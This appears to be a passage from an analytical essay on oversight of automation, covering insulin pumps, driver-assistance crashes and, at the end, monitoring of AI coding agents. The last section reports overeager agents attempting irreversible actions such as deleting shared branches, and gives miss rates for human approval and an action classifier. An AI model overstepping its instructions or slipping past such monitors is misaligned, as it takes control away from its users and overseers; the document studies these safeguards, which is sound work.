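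Early results from 24 adults suggest that MiniMed's Vivera algorithm may meet glucose targets without announcements (Bellini, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*). Full automation may be easier in type 2 diabetes, where many patients still make some insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose time in range was 53% with full automation and 38% with conventional treatment. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that another trial will enrol up to 350 adults.

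Patients can keep some control over a "fully closed-loop" system. In CLEAR, users could press a "Boost" button to temporarily increase insulin delivery or an "Ease Off" button to reduce it, and they could change the set point. The system was still a hybrid under the 2013 classification.

### Wrong entries, wrong readings and blocked tubes

Announcing a meal and not eating it is more dangerous than forgetting to announce one, which causes a high that the pump can slowly correct. If the patient in the table enters 60 grams and then skips lunch, she has 6 units of insulin with no food to match. In principle, that is enough to lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL, twice her starting level of 120. Stopping her background insulin for two hours withholds only 1.6 units. The pump can't supply carbohydrate, so she would have to eat about 44 grams to cover the rest.

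Some users deliberately enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten when the pump seems to be giving too little insulin for persistently high blood glucose. The false entry gets them a bolus that the program wouldn't have given. This is understandable because, according to Lal and colleagues, commercial systems respond imperfectly to unexpected changes and leave little room for personal adjustment. An experienced patient may also have information the program lacks, such as that she is coming down with flu.

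Entering a fake meal to get more insulin defeats the pump's safeguards, because the program accounts for food that the user won't eat. It also puts a false meal in the record, which can mislead a doctor reviewing the settings. In systems that adapt to a user's daily dose and mealtime patterns, as CamAPS FX does, false entries could affect later doses too. A Boost button is a better way to request more insulin because it signals that the user wants a stronger response and isn't about to eat. Participants in the adolescent version of the CLEAR trial were told not to use the button routinely, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*.

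Ngabonziza and colleagues are trying to detect unannounced meals from patterns in glucose and insulin, using data on 55 snacks eaten by five patients. That is too little data to show that a detector would work across patients. A false detection could also harm the patient if the pump responded with a full meal dose, so it would be safer for the pump to ask them first, at least while they are awake.

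Sensor errors can make the pump deliver the wrong amount of insulin even when the patient does everything right. Lying on a sensor can make it read too low, and the pump may then withhold insulin that the patient needs. A falsely high reading can trigger an unnecessary dose. Like the original MCAS, the pump usually relies on one sensor, although the patient can check the reading with a finger-prick test.

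Insulin may also fail to reach the body even when the pump gives the right dose. It flows through an infusion set, a thin tube and a short cannula under the skin, which can kink, clog or come loose. The program then counts insulin the patient never received. Because pumps usually hold only fast-acting insulin, ketoacidosis can develop within hours. In the 2019 trial, a failed infusion set caused the only case of ketoacidosis, which occurred in the automated group. That group also had 13 other reported episodes of high glucose or ketosis, compared with two in the control group, which was half the size. Infusion set problems caused nearly all of these episodes. Brown and colleagues suspect that the imbalance arose from stricter reporting for the experimental pump. High ketone levels were no more common with automation, which supports their explanation.

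### Dose limits, manual mode and recalls

Designers limit how much insulin the program can give on its own. In the system that Ngabonziza and colleagues describe, the pump can add a correction of at most 2 units to a meal dose, and only when glucose is above 150 mg/dL. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 300 when the illustrative patient's glucose is really 120. Without the cap, the program would add 4.5 units, but with it the program adds only 2. That smaller error could still take her glucose 80 mg/dL too low. Control-IQ adds a separate safety module to prevent low glucose.

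When automation stops, it is usually safest for the pump to return to a fixed background dose. According to an FDA recall record, users of a later version, Control-IQ+, should turn it off, and the pump will then follow their programmed profile without adjusting it. In March 2019, investigators in the trial found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an erroneous bolus when it restarted. They switched off the automation for 33 patients, typically for two weeks, and the patients managed their own doses until an update arrived. None came to serious harm.

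Patients also have to take over at less convenient times. The typical participant in that trial had automation active 90% of the time, which leaves more than two hours a day without it. Lal and colleagues report that some commercial systems switch to a limited or manual mode and require the user to intervene, sometimes because glucose has stayed high. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies here because someone who has relied on the pump for years may have to calculate doses again in the middle of the night.

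Recent safety notices about Tandem's pumps describe faults that could give patients too much insulin or too little. The FDA (2025) reported that a software defect affecting pumps paired with a particular sensor could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose and low blood sugar. A 2024 FDA record says that repeated crashes of a phone app could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery.

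Two notices in 2026 concerned unnecessary interventions by the Tandem Mobi pump. The April notice covered software that monitors the pump's vibration motor and could wrongly detect a failure. In *Insulin Pump Correction*, FDA told affected users to switch to their backup insulin. Dunne reported in *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* that more than 17,700 pumps in the United States had the faulty software.

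The November notice was more serious. Some Mobi pumps could falsely detect a blockage, sound an alarm and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October. The notice doesn't include the number of pumps in use, so an injury rate can't be calculated from it.

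Suspending delivery makes sense when the tube is blocked, because insulin can build up behind the blockage and enter the body all at once when it clears. But if the alarm is false, the suspension cuts off the insulin, and a patient who sleeps through the alarm may get none until morning.

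## Cars that steer while the driver watches and brake when the driver does not

In the same car, the driver and the automation can each act as a backup for the other. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver controls the car, and the car brakes if a crash is close and the driver hasn't reacted enough. With partial driving automation (level 2 on the SAE scale), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Many cars also use a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to check that the driver is watching.

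Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver does not, is a form of machine monitoring. Partial automation, in which the car steers while the driver watches, is a form of human control, and adding a camera that watches the driver makes it a hybrid. AEB roughly halves the crashes it is meant to prevent. Researchers have looked for a similar benefit from partial automation but have not found a clear one.

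### What happens when attention lapses

Ford's BlueCruise shows how the two arrangements fit together. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways Ford has approved. Elsewhere they must keep their hands on the wheel, and the car shows a warning if it detects no force on it for 15 seconds.

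Whenever BlueCruise is on, a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking.

| Unbroken time looking away from the road | Car's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 seconds | None |
| 5 seconds | A message and a chime, or only the message if the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime if the first alert was only a message |
| Longer | A continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel |
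| Still no response | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't see the lane lines |

A glance at the road lasting 0.2 seconds is enough to restart the five-second count.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road rather than the driver. Like Volvo's City Safety, Ford's system warns the driver first and then brakes, and it adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

The safeguards for a BlueCruise driver are their own eyes, the camera that checks them, and the emergency brake. The emergency brake depends on the same forward radar and camera as the automation, so it isn't an independent check. If the cruise control fails to recognise a stopped car, the emergency brake is likely to miss it too.

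Ford also deliberately limited the cruise control. Above 65 mph, it doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because a sign or a bridge support can look like a stopped car from far away. AEB has no such cut-off, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera signals give it high confidence. Drivers can also switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise.

### The evidence for automatic braking

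The largest study of AEB comes from a partnership between car makers and NHTSA, described in NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. Manufacturers supplied data on about 98 million vehicles of 168 models, and NHTSA supplied more than 21 million police crash reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched the two because police reports don't usually record which safety features a car has. The analysis used 2.1 million of the crashes, according to WardsAuto.

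MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), a release on Business Wire, reports that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–17 to 52% for 2021–23. Car makers are partners in the study and benefit from good results, but insurance researchers independently found the same 49% reduction for one Nissan model.

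The effect is much weaker for people outside cars. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others by 9%. Part of the gap is probably because a person is a smaller target than a car and can step into the road with little warning.

The 49% figure counts cars that hit the vehicle ahead, so it also leaves out cars that brake for no reason and are hit from behind. Nobody has published a reliable rate for needless braking across the fleet, so the best figures come from complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of emergency braking with nothing ahead, or about one complaint for every 6,000 vehicles. Six of the complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries. NHTSA expanded the investigation to about 3 million vehicles in 2024.

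Complaints undercount these events because most drivers who are frightened by one don't report it to a regulator. Even so, needless braking would have to cause a great many crashes to cancel out a benefit this large. The greater harm may be indirect. To avoid braking for bridges, designers set the system to brake only when it has stronger evidence of an obstacle, and it then misses some stopped cars. Auto GCAS makes a similar trade-off by waiting until the last moment to pull up, but it has the advantage of a map of the ground.

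### The search for a benefit from partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and its affiliate the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) looked for a similar benefit from partial automation. IIHS (2024) summarises their studies of Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMWs from 2013–17. HLDI used insurance claims. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that the technology might prevent.

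Her results for the Rogue look favourable at first. The table compares each version with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features.

| Equipment on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes | Lane-departure crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | 49% fewer | Not applicable |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% fewer | Not applicable |
| Lane-departure prevention alone | Not applicable | No significant change |
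| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, with the features above | 62% fewer | 44% fewer |

Something about these cars or their drivers other than ProPILOT Assist probably caused the extra reductions. If the system had caused them, they should have been larger on fast roads, where drivers are most likely to use it, but Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads. Below 37 mph, the system's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle, so it could hardly have prevented many crashes there.

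Headlights were one likely cause of the differences in crash rates. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. But other IIHS research found that better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, too little to explain a 44% difference. People who pay for the more expensive version may also drive differently.

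Another problem with the BMW comparison was that cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal crashes, so Cicchino couldn't separate the effects of the two systems. She looked only at lane departures and found no significant benefit.

HLDI's figures are smaller throughout. Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and partial automation did not reduce claims further. The 8% reduction is consistent with the 49% figure because the claims include parking scrapes and other collisions that AEB was never meant to stop. In a bulletin on Nissans, HLDI reported lower losses for cars with lane centering but warned that it might be premature to credit the feature.

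Neither body knew whether partial automation was on when a car crashed, which could hide a real effect. If drivers used the system for 10% of their miles and it halved the crash rate while on, total crashes would fall by only 5%. If it instead raised the crash rate by half while on, total crashes would rise by only 5%. Either change would be hard to detect, so the studies are stronger evidence against a large overall benefit than against a modest benefit or harm.

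More recent data are inconclusive. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes for cars with lane systems that actively intervene, but it groups lane centering with lane keeping and lane-departure warning. The Nissans and BMWs are also old, and newer systems may do better.

The two technologies can reasonably be expected to differ in how well they prevent crashes, because AEB leaves the driver's job unchanged while partial automation replaces it with supervision. The vigilance research discussed earlier found that people supervise badly when the machine seldom fails. Partial automation also has fewer crashes left to prevent, because the same car's AEB already stops many rear-end crashes.

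### How drivers adapt to attention warnings

Attention warnings are supposed to correct for this weakness. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tested how well the warnings work.

In one study, volunteers drove Volvos with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands while using it than while driving unaided. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system throughout the month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo study, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the beginning.

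The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. It examined what they did before, during and after each warning from Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little more than 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, which is one every three minutes at 60 mph.

Many of the drivers learned the timing of the warnings and responded just soon enough to stop them from escalating. Some did this so they could continue whatever was distracting them. The number of serious warnings is therefore a poor measure of attention. It can fall because drivers are watching the road or because they have learned when to touch the wheel.

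About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor measures turning force, so it can miss a hand that is only resting there. These warnings are mild but needless interventions, and they may teach drivers to respond by nudging the wheel rather than looking up. Data from fourteen people in one model of car can't show how common this habit is, but a camera can be fooled in a similar way.

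### The two BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. According to the NTSB, in the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he watched the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he watched the road for one of them. Each glance at the road restarted the count, and the software classified him as attentive.

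The driver had received two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Each alert got him to look up, but the system was not designed to add up the lapses.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. BlueCruise was holding the Ford at about 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit.

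The camera recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds. Its one saved photograph shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

The emergency brake did not activate in either crash. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, and its confidence was too low to trigger braking. Ford told investigators that it did not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary vehicle when travelling at highway speed at night.

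The NTSB found that the probable cause in both cases was the driver's failure to respond, which stemmed partly from overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio it also cited the car's inability to detect the Honda. In Philadelphia it cited the car's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise. Drivers could leave that feature off or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

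Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk, Shepardson reported for Reuters. That is a fair point about the Philadelphia crash, since a drunk driver is dangerous in any car. But in San Antonio, a seemingly sober driver looking for a charger was enough to explain the crash. The car's design allowed his behaviour until the impact.

Nobody knows how many similar crashes have happened. US rules require manufacturers to report serious crashes that involve partial automation, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

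### The distance covered during a handover

At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres every second. The table describes a BlueCruise driver who looks away, gets an alert after five seconds, and needs another 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. The reaction time and the braking rate of 7 metres per second squared are illustrative.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
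| Looking away until the first alert | 5 seconds | 156 m |
| Looking up, understanding and reaching the brake | 2.5 seconds | 78 m |
| Braking to a stop | 4.5 seconds | 70 m |
| Total | 12 seconds | 304 m |

In Philadelphia, the shape of the road gave drivers a clear view of the stopped cars from at least 160 metres away, unless traffic ahead blocked it. A driver already watching the road at 70 mph would need 148 metres to react and stop, which would leave little to spare. At the posted 45 mph, the same driver would need about 79 metres. A driver travelling at 70 mph who looked away 160 metres from the cars would have almost reached them by the time the first alert came.

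The table's 2.5 seconds is also only one possible value. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over, in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They found that the time people need varies too much for any fixed allowance to suit everyone. Drivers take over badly if the allowance is too short and become less alert if it is too long. The researchers favour an allowance that adapts to the driver and the situation.

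### A controller that has to warn in time

Computer scientists have tried to build the warning time into the design. Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), set four requirements for a car that drives itself but sometimes needs a person:

- It must decide whether to call the driver from what it has already observed, not from a guess about the future.
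- It must call the driver at least *T* steps before it could reach an unsafe state, where *T* is the driver's response time.
- It must drive correctly until it calls, and remain safe for the next *T* − 1 steps.
- It must call as little as possible.

Their method treats driving as a game between the car and everything around it. If the car has a strategy that works whatever the other vehicles do, it needs no driver. If not, the software builds a graph of every sequence of moves by which the others could force a failure. It removes the states that are fewer than *T* steps from failure, since a warning there would come too late. It then looks for the set of transitions with the lowest total weight that, when cut, leaves no path from the start to failure. On the road, the software calls the driver whenever one of those transitions occurs.

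The main trade-off is when to warn the driver. An earlier warning gives the driver more time but is less likely to be justified. The danger often never develops, and the person then drives for longer than necessary.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where car A has to keep car B in sight, while car C may get between them. A fully automatic controller can't guarantee success, because C can block both the view and the path. With *T* set to one step, the software found three combinations of moves by B and C that should trigger a warning. The example involved no human drivers, and one step on a grid is very different from 2.5 seconds on a highway.

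The guarantee also holds only if the car recognises the problem in time. To give 2.5 seconds' notice at 70 mph, it must do so 78 metres before the last point at which a driver could still avoid the hazard. The Ford in Philadelphia recognised the stopped car at 15 metres. Level 2 systems avoid this requirement because they don't guarantee a warning, so the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to recognise it.

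Li and colleagues thought it unsafe to let an automatic controller override a person, because designers can't fully model the surroundings. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) allows such overrides in a simulation of one car following another. Its controller first sends the driver a hint to reassess the situation, and in a stronger mode it replaces the driver's acceleration with its own. The record of automatic emergency braking (AEB) supports overriding the driver when the action is brief and the alternative is a crash. Li and colleagues' worry is still reasonable when the action is powerful and the measurement behind it may be wrong, as with the 737 MAX.

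### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) extends partial automation from highways to city streets, where it handles traffic lights and turns. The driver must still watch it constantly.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the system. According to a Xinhua report reproduced in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

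The agency was escalating its investigation by April 2026, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). In June it opened another after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he was using an automated driving assistance system. His statement doesn't establish what the car was doing, and opening an investigation doesn't mean the agency has found a defect. Fifty-eight reports also can't show whether these cars run red lights more often than people do, because that comparison requires knowing how far the system has driven.

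A supervising driver may have little time to react at a red light. At 40 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start about 53 metres before the stop line. A driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can wait until about 23 metres. If the driver expects the car to stop, the first sign of trouble is that it passes the 53-metre point without braking, which leaves 1.7 seconds to start braking hard. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so some attentive drivers would be too late. The only safe habit is to brake early whenever in doubt, which gives up much of the system's convenience.

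### Mode confusion

Mode confusion happens when a person misjudges which party is in charge of a task. Drivers may think the car is steering when it isn't, or expect it to stop when it won't.

One cause is that the same action has different effects in different cars. The Verge Today (2024) describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners. If the driver steers a little within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise switch off lane centering. A Ford driver who borrows a Tesla could nudge the wheel, relax their grip and wrongly assume that the car is still following the lane.

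The NTSB cites research that drivers who share the steering with the car stay more engaged when the system yields easily to their hands, although the car then holds the centre of the lane less precisely. This advantage applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel.

The car can also change modes by itself. For example, BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required if the driver accelerates past 80 mph, and displays a different icon. On the San Antonio trip, the driver twice received a message to put his hands on the wheel after such a change and did so within two seconds each time. The message made the change clear to him. But the owner's manual didn't mention that above 65 mph, cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles, so a driver who has seen the car brake smoothly for a queue at 50 mph has good reason to expect the same at 70.

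Some owners don't understand that they have to keep watching the road. In another IIHS survey, which the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had locked them out during a drive, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. The systems lock drivers out after repeated inattention, so they return control to people who have just been inattentive.

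### What the rules require

The US standard for automatic braking, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, has the most demanding speed requirements of the current rules. New cars and other light vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at up to 62 mph, and must avoid pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, automatic braking must activate but needn't prevent the crash. The requirements for vehicles ahead also apply at night. To limit needless braking, the standard includes tests in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

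The NTSB calculated how the standard could have affected the San Antonio crash. A car that just meets the 62 mph requirement has to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) before a stopped vehicle. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% in a 74 mph impact and under 1% at 39 mph. The standard doesn't guarantee this result, because it sets no minimum reduction in speed above 62 mph.

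NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected some technical details of the braking rule and rejected the industry's other requests for changes. NHTSA's 2025 notice of the same title delayed the effective date of those corrections. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the rule, and small ones have another year. Harris, Cheatum and Brown, lawyers who track the rule, reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left car makers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form. The 2029 deadline was still official in April 2026.

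The European Union's rules start earlier but require less from automatic braking. All new cars have needed AEB for vehicles ahead since July 2024 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The underlying technical standard, UN Regulation 152, applies only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), so it would not have covered either BlueCruise crash. New cars must also have intelligent speed assistance, which can warn a driver who exceeds the limit.

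The EU is stricter about attention. Since July 2026, every new car has needed a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether or not the car is steering. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come after about 3.5 seconds of looking away, compared with Ford's five. For its top scores, Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European buyers, also looks for a warning after a total of 10 seconds looking away within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under that test, the San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would probably have triggered a warning, and his brief glances at the end wouldn't have reset the count.

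UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance. It has been in force since September 2024 in countries that apply it, including EU members. The driver remains responsible, but the system must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings and bring the car to a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers must design against mode confusion and must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

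The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent standard for monitoring drivers. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that add up the driver's short glances away from the road and detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. It has also asked Ford to make both changes in its new vehicles, and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is steering.

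## AI software agents: human approval, automated monitoring and stop orders

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other programs or sending messages. In a partly automated car, a person supervises the driving, sometimes while being monitored by a camera. AI agents often have another overseer, a second program that checks the agent's actions.

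In one large test, people who had to approve an AI agent's commands stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated checker stopped it 89% of the time. The checker did far worse in a separate test with ambiguous tasks. AI companies don't yet regard their newest monitors as reliable enough to be the main defence. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

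### One coding task

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and then "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's computer, while others are on a shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes the branch request from a log of real incidents and explains how the permission system would handle it.

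1. The programmer sets the goal. For a bigger job, the agent may first present a plan for the programmer to accept or reject.
2. The agent reads and searches the code. This needs no permission because it changes nothing.
3. The agent edits files. In manual mode it asks first. In auto mode, edits inside the project go ahead because the programmer can review and undo them later.
4. The agent proposes a command. In manual mode, the command waits on the screen until the programmer approves it. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks it instead.
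5. The agent tries to delete a group of branches from the shared server. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.
6. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and calls the programmer.

The programmer can also interrupt at any point. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for most individual and team subscribers.

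The classifier receives the programmer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines the actions the first one flagged. With the first check alone, the system would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second check cuts needless blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In terms of the earlier risk formula, Anthropic accepted a lower *d* in exchange for a much lower *f*.

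### Three parties in a scheme made for two

The 2013 classification assumes that control and monitoring take place between a person and a machine. The programmer who directs Claude Code fits its definition of human control. The classifier does not fit machine monitoring, because it monitors another machine rather than a person. A different safeguard may check the programmer's requests for signs of misuse, which is machine monitoring in the original sense. Calling the whole arrangement a hybrid is correct but does not specify whether each safeguard monitors a person or a machine.

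| Overseer | What it watches | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's plans, commands and progress | Approve, reject, interrupt, change the goal |
| Action classifier | The agent's commands, compared with the user's instructions | Block a command; call the user after repeated blocks |
| Misuse safeguard | The user's requests | Refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model |
| Developer's monitors and staff | Records of many sessions | Investigate, pause or halt |

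The action classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so it has to interpret the user's words as well as the agent's command. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

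When a user and a monitor disagree, the user can make the final decision if the monitor is there to protect them from the agent, since they know what they meant. This doesn't work for a monitor that protects other people from the user, because a person seeking help with a weapon would override it.

### How people supervise Claude Code

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 study in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. According to the software company Cosmic, these experienced users had around 750 sessions.

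Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That interpretation is plausible, but people don't interrupt only to correct the agent. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the study's most common reasons for interrupting: to supply missing technical context (32%), because the agent seemed slow or stuck (17%), or because the person had enough help to continue alone (7%). Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise from 5% to 9% without anyone paying closer attention. The study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions either group caught.

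Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). Like a Waymo car's requests for help, these pauses can't catch a mistake when the agent is confident it is right. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

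On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87% of the actions in simple tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one.

Most of the actions carried little risk. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures rely on Claude's own ratings of almost a million actions, and Anthropic sometimes couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. They also predate the switch to auto mode, so people probably approve individual commands less often now.

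### What approval catches

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* notes that the high acceptance rate also suggests most requests are routine.

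A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

Anthropic tested reviewers directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in isolated environments. Partway through each session, researchers secretly replaced a routine request with a plainly dangerous command. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that 143 testers blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

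The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. Alert fatigue and complacency could explain that decline, but they can't explain why five in six testers missed the command near the start. Testers may have missed it because they had little to lose in an isolated environment, and programmers protecting their own work might look harder. They may also have missed it because a single line of code often doesn't reveal what it will do.

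The classifier's own miss rate varies enormously with the test.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | People | 86% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Classifier | 11% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Classifier | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | Classifier | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | Classifier | 81% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test whose result is reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Its tasks were hard by design, so 81% isn't the miss rate to expect in ordinary work. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The planted commands were openly dangerous, which favors a classifier, so they can't show whether people would do better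 than it when the danger depends on what the user meant.

Requiring a person to answer every prompt, in addition to running the classifier, would add little protection against the planted commands. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the person would catch 13.6% of the 11% that the classifier missed, raising the total caught from 89% to about 90.5%.

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, among sessions its safety systems had flagged for further review, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted test because users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision, but its figures still deserve some weight because it published the 17% miss rate itself.

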